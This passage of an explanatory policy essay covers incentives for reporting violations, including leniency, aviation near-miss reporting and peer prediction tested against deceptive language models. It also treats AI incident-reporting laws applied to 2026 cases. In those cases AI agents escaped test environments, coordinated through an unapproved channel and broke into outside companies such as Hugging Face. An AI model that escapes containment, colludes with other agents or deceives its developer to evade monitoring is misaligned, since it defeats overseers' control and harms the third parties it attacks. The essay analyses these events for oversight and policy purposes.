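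A violator may also learn how likely it is to be caught only after breaking the rule, such as when it finds out whether a camera was working. Feess and Walzl (2006), in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, note that the chance to report is then a valuable option. In the same example, a company that doesn't yet know its risk expects to pay $110,000 without leniency. If the penalty for a reported violation is also $110,000, the company can confess if its risk turns out to be 20% and keep quiet if it is 2%, when silence costs $20,000 on average. This lowers its expected cost to $65,000. Feess and Walzl show that, when risks are spread evenly over a range, the best discount gets smaller as the range gets wider.

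Some companies also fail to report violations because they underestimate their chances of being caught. Others don't know they have broken a rule, perhaps because nobody told them that a chemical they use is regulated.

Leniency should therefore bring in many reports of violations that the regulator had a fair chance of finding, but few reports of violations it would never have learned about otherwise. Regulators most need help with the second kind, where they cannot check the account.

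### Leniency at the EPA

In the early 1990s, some American companies checked their own emissions, found that practices they had thought harmless were illegal, and told the authorities. These companies received large fines, so others could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to check.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to reduce fines for companies that disclose their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that EPA fines have two parts, one that punishes the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back whatever the company gained from it, such as the money saved by not buying a filter. Under the policy, the EPA waives the whole punitive part if the company finds the violation through a regular auditing programme, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and cooperates. If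 the company finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA called the policy a success. But Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the disclosed violations with those the EPA had found itself, and the two groups looked very different.

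| Type of violation | Found by the EPA | Disclosed under the Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

The telephone company GTE alone accounted for 511 violations, all for failing to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such paperwork can matter, because firefighters need to know what is in a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines that the EPA proposed before any discount, and these too suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

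The two-part fine could explain much of this. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company saved $500,000 by not buying a filter, would face a further $200,000 in punishment, and has a 10% chance of being caught. Staying silent costs it $70,000 on average. Reporting under the Audit Policy costs it $500,000, because the EPA still takes back what it saved. A company that forgot to file a form about its batteries has saved almost nothing, so reporting costs it almost nothing. A policy with these rules would attract mainly confessions about forms, even if it waived the punishment. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, so some of the worst violations don't qualify even if the company wants to report them.

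Disclosing a minor violation could still be useful if it identified companies that police themselves well. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also treated self-reports as a sign of good self-policing and moved enforcement resources away from those firms.

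In an earlier version of the research, Toffel and Short found that accidents causing toxic pollution became less common at facilities that committed to self-policing, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, not for those with a history of problems. If regulators inspect every company that confesses less often, a company with a bad record could get fewer inspections by disclosing some missing paperwork. It would be safer to reserve this reward for companies whose past inspections had gone well.

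Neither study could directly observe what companies kept to themselves. A regulator could get closer by choosing at random which firms audit themselves and which ones its inspectors visit, so that the two groups should have about the same number of violations. Suppose the inspectors found 40 violations per 100 firms, while the self-auditing firms reported only 15. Some self-auditing firms might be hiding violations, and others might have missed ones that a trained inspector would notice. The comparison couldn't separate the two, but in either case a regulator that relied on self-audits would overestimate compliance.

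### Who benefits inside a company

A reduced penalty for the company doesn't necessarily help the manager who broke the law. Masaki Iwasaki's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* models a manager who owns shares in her firm and a board that decides whether to investigate her. If the board finds a crime and reports it, the firm pays less, but prosecutors may charge the manager.

A moderate discount for confessing gives the board a reason to investigate, which makes crime riskier for the manager. If the discount is too large, her shares lose little value when the firm confesses, and senior executives are hard to prosecute, so she has less to fear. As the discount grows, crime therefore becomes less likely at first and then more likely.

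The model assumes that the board wants what is best for the firm and isn't involved in the wrongdoing. When the people who decide whether to report might go to prison themselves, a discount on the corporate fine gives them little reason to come forward.

### Safe harbours

Some laws offer more than a reduced penalty. A safe harbour protects anyone who meets certain conditions from punishment for particular conduct. Under an immunity law, a company that promptly reports and corrects a violation pays no penalty. A privilege prevents opponents from obtaining a company's internal audit or using it in court. By August 2001, 26 American states had given environmental audits immunity, privilege or both.

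The EPA objected to what it called "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that went too far. Industry complained that the EPA's own policy was too weak. The policy was only a guideline for officials, so a company that confessed had no enforceable right to the discount. It was also unclear when the EPA would bring criminal charges. A company deciding whether to report has to consider that the regulator might change its mind.

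Privilege can also defeat its purpose. It encourages a company to look for problems, because the results can't be used against it, but it also makes problems the company finds but doesn't report harder for outsiders to prove. This lowers the probability of detection in the expected-penalty model. Protecting only what the company reports avoids this, since a company that keeps its findings to itself gets no protection.

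Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they already have a lot. Otherwise a company could wait until investigators were about to catch it, then confess and get the same discount.

Safe harbours can protect outsiders as well as violators. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends them for independent researchers who test AI models.

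### Why pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

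The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting such near misses the following year. Many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

Pilots also get some protection if the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else. A pilot who filed a report within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found another in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Even a pilot who thinks detection is unlikely therefore loses little by filing a report, and may avoid a penalty.

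The pilot also has a reason to want the regulator to know the truth, because a confusing chart that nearly sends her into a mountain may do so again the next time she flies there. In the cheap talk model, the bias between pilot and regulator is small once the threat of punishment is gone, so a report can be informative even though nobody checks it.

Immunity encourages much less honest reporting when the regulator and the party reporting want different things. An airline that saves money by postponing maintenance would lose the savings if it told the regulator, even if it paid no fine. A pilot who flew drunk gets no protection from the scheme, and so has a strong reason to keep quiet. Confidential reporting works well for honest errors, hazards and near misses, but poorly for deliberate violations.

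To get these reports, the FAA gives up the ability to punish the pilots. It also can't use the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because pilots choose what to report. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have become more common, or pilots may have become more likely to report it.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on reporting systems in transport and medicine to recommend a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. Reports would at first be mandatory only for severe, narrowly defined events, while voluntary reporting would cover lesser harms. They warn that broad or vague duties can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports. The division makes sense given the pilots' experience, since companies have most reason to hide severe events.

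### Scoring reports against each other

Leniency works only if the truth might come out, and confidential reporting depends on people wanting to share it. To reward honesty when nobody will ever learn the right answer, economists have developed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports help predict what others report.

Each reporter's score is

log P(peer's report given the reporter's) − log P(peer's report)

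The first term measures how predictable the peer's report is after hearing from the reporter, and the second measures how predictable it was before. The score is positive if the reporter's report makes the peer's actual answer look more likely.

Suppose two neighbours of a factory each report whether it released smoke last night, which it does on half of nights. Each neighbour is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of nights, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%.

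Before hearing from either neighbour, an outsider would give a 50% chance that the second one will say "smoke". If the first says "smoke", the chance rises to 68%. With natural logarithms, each neighbour earns log(0.68 / 0.50), about +0.31, if their reports match, and log(0.32 / 0.50), about −0.45, if they conflict. An honest neighbour with an honest peer earns 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45 on average, which is about +0.07. If he says the opposite of what he saw, he matches his peer only 32% of the time and earns about −0.21 on average.

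| What the neighbours do | How often they match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 68% | +0.07 |
| One lies, the other is honest | 32% | −0.21 for the liar |
| One guesses, the other is honest | 50% | −0.07 for the guesser |
| Both lie | 68% | +0.07 |
| Both always say "smoke" | 100% | +0.31 or 0 |

Peer prediction, which pays people based on how their answers compare with others' answers, rewards honesty only for someone who expects others to be honest. If two neighbours both reverse their answers, they match as often as two honest people would and earn the same.

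The last row has two values because the score depends on who calculates the probabilities. If the outsider still assumes that both neighbours are honest, the neighbours can earn +0.31 every night without looking out of the window. If she notices that they always say "smoke", she will predict that answer without any help, so both probabilities become 100% and the score falls to zero.

Subtracting the second term also gives people a reason to report unpopular answers honestly. Suppose the factory releases smoke on 95% of nights, and one neighbour sees a clear sky. He is probably mistaken, and there is about a 70% chance that his peer will say "smoke". A scheme that paid people only for agreeing would tempt him to say "smoke" too. Under the peer prediction score, he earns about +0.015 on average for reporting what he saw and −0.011 for saying "smoke", because a match on a rare answer is worth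 more than a match on a common one.

### Testing peer prediction on language models

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. This becomes unreliable if the graded model is better at misleading than the grader is at noticing. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested whether peer prediction could do better.

In their method, several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is how much its answer improves the expert's prediction. The method repeats this for every pair of models and never uses the correct answer.

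In the training experiment, the researchers first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the model being trained. The results were worse when a model graded the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

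Qiu and colleagues also tested whether each method could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold, and it worked better as the gap grew. They suggest that an expert that can't work out the answer alone has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and receives a lower score.

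Most of the deceptive models lied because the researchers had told them to. But the results were similar with a model that had learned through ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people.

The method is limited because using a larger expert does not improve it. In a test of how well scores correlated with correct answers, the best expert had 0.5 billion parameters and reached a correlation of 0.19. An expert with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of −0.16, meaning it tended to give wrong answers higher scores. A grader with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. (All these correlations are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong, while scores vary continuously.) A developer with a capable grader it can trust may therefore do better to use that grader.

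The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models have more similar expectations about science and mathematics than about other subjects.

The basic proof that honesty is the best choice assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, which economists call a shared prior. If one neighbour thinks the other is usually wrong, he may expect to score better by lying. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly the best choice without a shared prior, as long as there are enough models and experts, all drawn from the same varied population.

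This guarantee can require many models and experts. The number depends on how strongly answers are related, how far beliefs differ, how many answers are possible, and how much temptation to lie is tolerated. With four possible answers and fairly modest values for the other factors, the formula gives about 1,500 models and as many experts. The main training experiment had four models and one expert, so its encouraging results are empirical and not guaranteed by the theorem.

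The proofs also don't cover models that lie together. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. The method worked better against two deceptive models when the expert had 0.36 billion parameters, but results were mixed against three. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, might give the same false answer without coordinating.

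### When nobody else knows

The exam-style questions in these experiments had answers that several models could work out independently. But a developer required to report whether an agent left its test environment may be the only party that knows. A regulator could ask other developers the same question, but they would only be guessing, and peer prediction can't reward a report for predicting a guess. If the peer is right half the time, the chance that it says "yes" is 50% whatever the developer says, so the score is log(0.50 / 0.50), which is zero whether the developer lies or tells the truth.

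The method could help with an event that left traces in more than one place. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies had records, so each company's account could have helped to predict the other's. But a regulator with access to Hugging Face's logs would read them instead of using the method.

A regulator could also question several of the developer's employees separately. They would have seen the same evidence, so their answers should predict each other's. But they have the same employer and often own shares in it, and if they all deny the escape, their answers will match too. If the escape affected nobody else, the regulator would still need a record that the developer's staff can't alter, or an employee willing to contradict the others.

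## Incident reports by AI developers

Lawmakers have mostly required AI developers to report serious incidents and threatened to fine those that don't, a simpler approach than leniency or peer prediction. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws. As of December 2026, California's and the EU's are in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk. Illinois's takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

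| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
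| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None specified |
| Who normally receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

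The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. They apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the states can fine a developer for failing to report only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes this limit in California, and the other two states share it. A smaller developer must still report incidents, but these provisions set no fine if it doesn't.

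New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. An amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If each unreported incident counted as a separate violation, hiding ten could now cost a developer up to $28 million in New York and $10 million in California.

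The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's statute, as reproduced on CounselStack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses only the second test. This is stricter because a company can delay a formal determination by postponing the meeting where it would be made.

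A report to a state can be very short. California asks only for the date, a brief description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer must therefore classify the event before the state hears about it, which leaves room for the developer to classify it in its own favour. The developer may amend its report if it learns more later, but none of the three reporting provisions requires it to.

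Members of the public can report incidents too, but the agencies are required to review only the reports from developers. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

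The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

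The code also requires much more than the states do. The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The EU's fines can be much larger than the American ones. In an earlier example, a developer stood to gain $20 million by hiding an escape, and a 5% chance of a $1 million fine did almost nothing to deter it. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. At the same 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $30 million, more than the developer would gain by hiding the escape. But $600 million is the maximum fine, and it would apply only if the law required the developer to report the escape.

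None of the four reporting duties requires the developer to tell the victim. If a developer's agents break into a company that doesn't notice, the developer can comply fully with any of these laws without telling the company, which may find out only if the authorities tell it.

### The state definition and the Hugging Face breach

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the break-in.

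The definition has four categories, and the breach clearly falls outside the first three.

| Category | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or changing or stealing them, that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk coming true | Harm far below the scale of a catastrophe |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Possibly a loss of control, but no known death or injury |
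| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The second category depends on the legal definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The laws list the kinds of conduct that count, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach looks like both, but the damage was much too small. New York and Illinois exclude a fall in a company's share price when calculating the damage.

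Only the fourth category covers incidents in which nobody has yet suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena set three conditions for it, all of which must hold.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, and early accounts suggested that they were trying to complete the test with stolen answers. This could count as deceiving OpenAI, but the agents may simply have used whatever methods worked. The public accounts in July did not establish whether they tried to hide their actions.

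METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. These findings strengthen the case that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but they don't settle whether the agents did so by deception, since an agent can use an unapproved channel without meaning to conceal it.

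The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Arnold and Llerena find it more plausible that the exception for such evaluations doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company, although OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to produce hacking.

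The last condition, that the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in AI capability increases the possible harm a little, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. But the laws list this kind of conduct as a route to catastrophe, and METR later showed that hundreds of agents had worked together on the breach. Experts could reasonably disagree about how much this increases the risk.

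The law requires a report only if all three conditions are met, which can be unlikely even when each seems fairly likely. Suppose a company's lawyers estimate a 60% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply, and a 30% chance that the court would see a materially higher risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is only about 14%. The lawyers could honestly advise the company that it probably has no duty to report.

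The definition is also circular, because the duty to hand over information under the law depends on what that information would show. Officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or what it implies about future risk, until they have details that only the developer holds.

California accepted the narrow reading. State officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the threshold by the end of November. That month, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the company had told the public about only 27 of more than 80 incidents. Under the narrow reading, the state's own reporting law may have allowed OpenAI to stay silent about the rest.

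A narrow definition also weakens whistleblower protection. Illinois's bill protects safety staff who disclose either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the law didn't require the company to report an escape, its silence doesn't violate the reporting duty. An employee who wanted to tell the state would have to rely on the second ground, and would need to reasonably believe that the escape revealed a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

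### Whether the EU duty applied

The EU's definition leads to a similar argument. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't obviously fit any of these.

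Fischer and Presta therefore consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's non-binding guidance supports their view, since it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

The code of practice also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the suspicious activity with Hugging Face, its first report was due by 25 July. But a voluntary code can't widen the legal definition for a company that hasn't signed it, and even a signatory could dispute whether a particular breach was serious.

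The duty also seems to cover events during testing, before a company releases a model, because Recital 115 of the EU AI Act refers to serious incidents that "the development or use of the model causes". Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create duties themselves.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta, who link the decision to press coverage from October. An investigation could make the dispute over the original duty less important, because Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission formally request documents or information from a developer, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores the request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

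Under a general duty to report, a company that stays silent can say that it didn't think an event qualified. If the Commission formally requests a list of every occasion since May on which an agent reached a system outside the test environment, the company no longer gets to decide whether each event was serious, and leaving one out makes its answer incomplete. But the Commission has to know enough to ask, and in this case it learned of the breach from companies that had chosen to disclose it.

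### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

With such narrow duties, most of what the public knows about escapes in 2026 came from voluntary disclosure, victims and other outsiders. The main cases differ in who found the problem and how long the developer took to tell anyone. (Dashes mark details that remain unclear.)

| Incident | Who brought it to light | When the developer knew | Whom it told, and when | What outsiders added |
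|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | The public on 21 July, and also the EU's AI Office | The first public warning, and two investigations |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | About a month before it told the government | The Australian government, by email to a general public inbox | – |
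| Agent activity on DseWiki, a German site | Outside researchers | – | – | The documentation of the incident |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Anthropic, by reviewing about 141,000 past test runs | During the review | The public on 30 July | – |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during an outside laboratory's test | *The Wall Street Journal* | Nearly two months before the public did | The public, when the newspaper asked for comment | The question that led Google to confirm it |

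OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack was the fastest. It came one day after the company linked the attack to its own agent, well within even a 72-hour deadline. But Hugging Face had publicly reported five days earlier that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. By the time OpenAI spoke, it had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had its own records and many people were trying to work out whose agent it was.

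There was less outside pressure in the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited about a month and then wrote to an inbox meant for the general public. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The delay is understandable, since an early report may be wrong, but that isn't a good reason to wait, because the victim needs to know immediately that someone has been inside its systems, even if nobody can yet explain how.

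Google took even longer. If the American reporting duties had covered these events, the Medicare and Google disclosures would have missed both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines. The Hugging Face disclosure would have met them if OpenAI had also sent it to the right agency. A wider legal duty would therefore have made the most difference in the Medicare and Google cases, where the company felt less pressure to disclose.

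Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest example of a developer reporting incidents when it was not about to be caught. The company searched its own records and reported three breaches in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the breaches dated back to April and happened during misconfigured evaluations, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic had evidently missed the breaches when they happened, so it could report them only because it had kept the records and later paid to have them reviewed.

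The publicity around OpenAI may have encouraged Anthropic's disclosure, which came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By then, a company that disclosed a similar problem could expect more sympathy than OpenAI had received, and a company that hid one would look worse. The timing alone can't show whether this affected Anthropic's decision.

OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing a technical report and giving METR and Redwood Research access to its evidence. Without METR, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how many agents took part and what their goals appeared to be. But OpenAI decided whether there would be an outside investigation. GovAI notes that the investigations of this year's incidents were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

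Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's technical report gave journalists, regulators and lawyers much more material than a two-line statement would have, which may discourage rivals from being equally open.

### Incidents that nobody found

These cases can't show what share of incidents developers report, because an incident appears on the list only if someone found it and made it public. For example, an agent might have entered a small company's server and copied a file without the company noticing. If the agent's developer didn't check the logs, or checked them and said nothing, the incident would not be on the list.

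The cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. A developer that reviews 141,000 old runs will probably find more incidents than one that reviews 1,000, even if its models behave better. The 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to investigators could reflect a worse safety record, a more thorough search, or a broader definition of an incident.

If two groups have searched for incidents separately, the number that both found can be used to estimate how many are missing. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

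Suppose a developer's own review finds 20 break-ins, and outside researchers working from victims' records find 10, four of which are also on the developer's list. The developer therefore found 40% of the researchers' cases. If it also found 40% of all break-ins, there were about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 26 different break-ins, which leaves about 24 that neither group found.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. But a noisy attack on a well-run company is easier for both sides to find than a quiet one on a company that keeps no records. The lists therefore overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. The method also needs descriptions of individual incidents, because nobody can match two lists using only their totals. California will soon publish anonymised and aggregated information,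 which may be too vague to match.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code asks developers to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. This would give a developer something like a second list of incidents. It could help the developer learn about a break-in that its own monitoring missed, but not if the victims don't know whose agent attacked them.

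### What American federal law requires

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. In September, CNA, a Singaporean news organisation, described older laws that might apply instead. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are.

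An escaped agent can easily fall outside all of these rules. Google's parent company is publicly traded, but break-ins at three other firms may be too small to affect the value of such a large company. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks didn't expose personal data. They add that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without permission, a requirement that is hard to apply when an AI system acted on its own.

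A bill in Congress would require developers to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and audits. An auditor might discover an incident that a company had hidden, but the accord creates no legal duty to report it to the authorities.

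### Reporting near misses

Most proposals for reform start with which events developers must report. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology or cyberattacks, or show that safety measures failed. They would also require a report whenever there is loss of control or deception, but wouldn't limit reporting to those cases.

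The strongest argument for this change is that OpenAI's staff saw two warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, around 26 May and on 27 June. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 72 hours, a regulator could have received one report by the end of May, about six weeks before the breach, and another by 30 June.

Those reports might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's own on-call staff saw no need to stop the run in June, and an official with a short summary and no access to the system would have been less able to see the danger. Still, a second report within five weeks might have led someone to ask whether the two were connected, a question OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't ask in time.

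One objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Anthropic's review found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs. If one run in 500 also involved a minor breach of the test's rules, such as an agent trying to open a blocked web address, that would add about 282 near misses. If an official needed one working day to assess each, one company's review would keep her busy for more than a year, and she could easily overlook the three serious cases.

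Regulators could reduce this burden by asking for different amounts of detail about different events. If an agent enters a system outside the test environment, the developer could report the event within days. It could report failed attempts in a quarterly table of counts, with a few examples. The states already have a channel for this, because large developers must send them regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. But a developer that makes no assessments has nothing to summarise, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for the assessments themselves.

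The wording of a broader trigger would also matter. "An agent accessed a system that its developer had not authorised it to use" is much easier to apply than a test of deception, because logs can record such an event. But a developer could then avoid reports by authorising nearly everything in advance. If the rules of a test allowed agents to visit any public website, an agent that got into a badly protected site might not have broken them. A better trigger would also depend on whether the system's owner had given permission, since the developer can't change that by rewriting its own rules.

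Lawmakers are unlikely to get the definition right the first time. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited powers to update it, dropping events that have become well understood and adding new ones. Developers would then be less certain about what they must report, but they are already quite uncertain about what "deception" means.

### Keeping evidence and finding the source

A duty to report is of little use if the developer can't reconstruct what happened. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The state laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but their incident-reporting provisions don't say which records of an agent's activity they must keep. Developers that sign the EU's code must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. According to Act legal, the reason to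 document events as they happen is that companies can easily lose or overwrite evidence before they realise an incident has occurred.

Storing all logs forever would be expensive, and they might contain personal data or trade secrets. Keeping them for a limited time would still have helped in 2026. Anthropic found break-ins that were up to about three months old, and under a rule that let developers delete logs after 30 days, the evidence could have been gone. A developer could, for example, keep complete records for a year and after that keep only the records of runs in which an agent had used a network.

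GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, the public learned that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agent was its own. If agents carried a mark that identified their developer, victims would not have to wait for the developer to come forward. In the expected-penalty model, this would increase the probability of detection in the cases where it is now lowest. The mark would be less effective if the agent removed it, which an agent capable of escaping its test environment might also be able to do.

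### Investigations by outsiders

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules currently require these investigations. A developer that investigates itself decides which transcripts to read and when to stop, and it may reach the least embarrassing explanation even when acting in good faith.

Arnold and Llerena list what investigators would need to find out about an event like the Hugging Face breach, and a two-line report contains almost none of it. Investigators would ask how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how the models differed from those sold to the public. They would also ask how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned those affected.

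Such investigations are expensive for everyone involved, and few people have the skills to carry them out. That is a good reason to reserve them for events in which an agent reached someone else's systems or came close, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether to have one. If certain kinds of events trigger an investigation automatically, an open company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage to a secretive one by agreeing to be investigated.

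### Protecting companies that report

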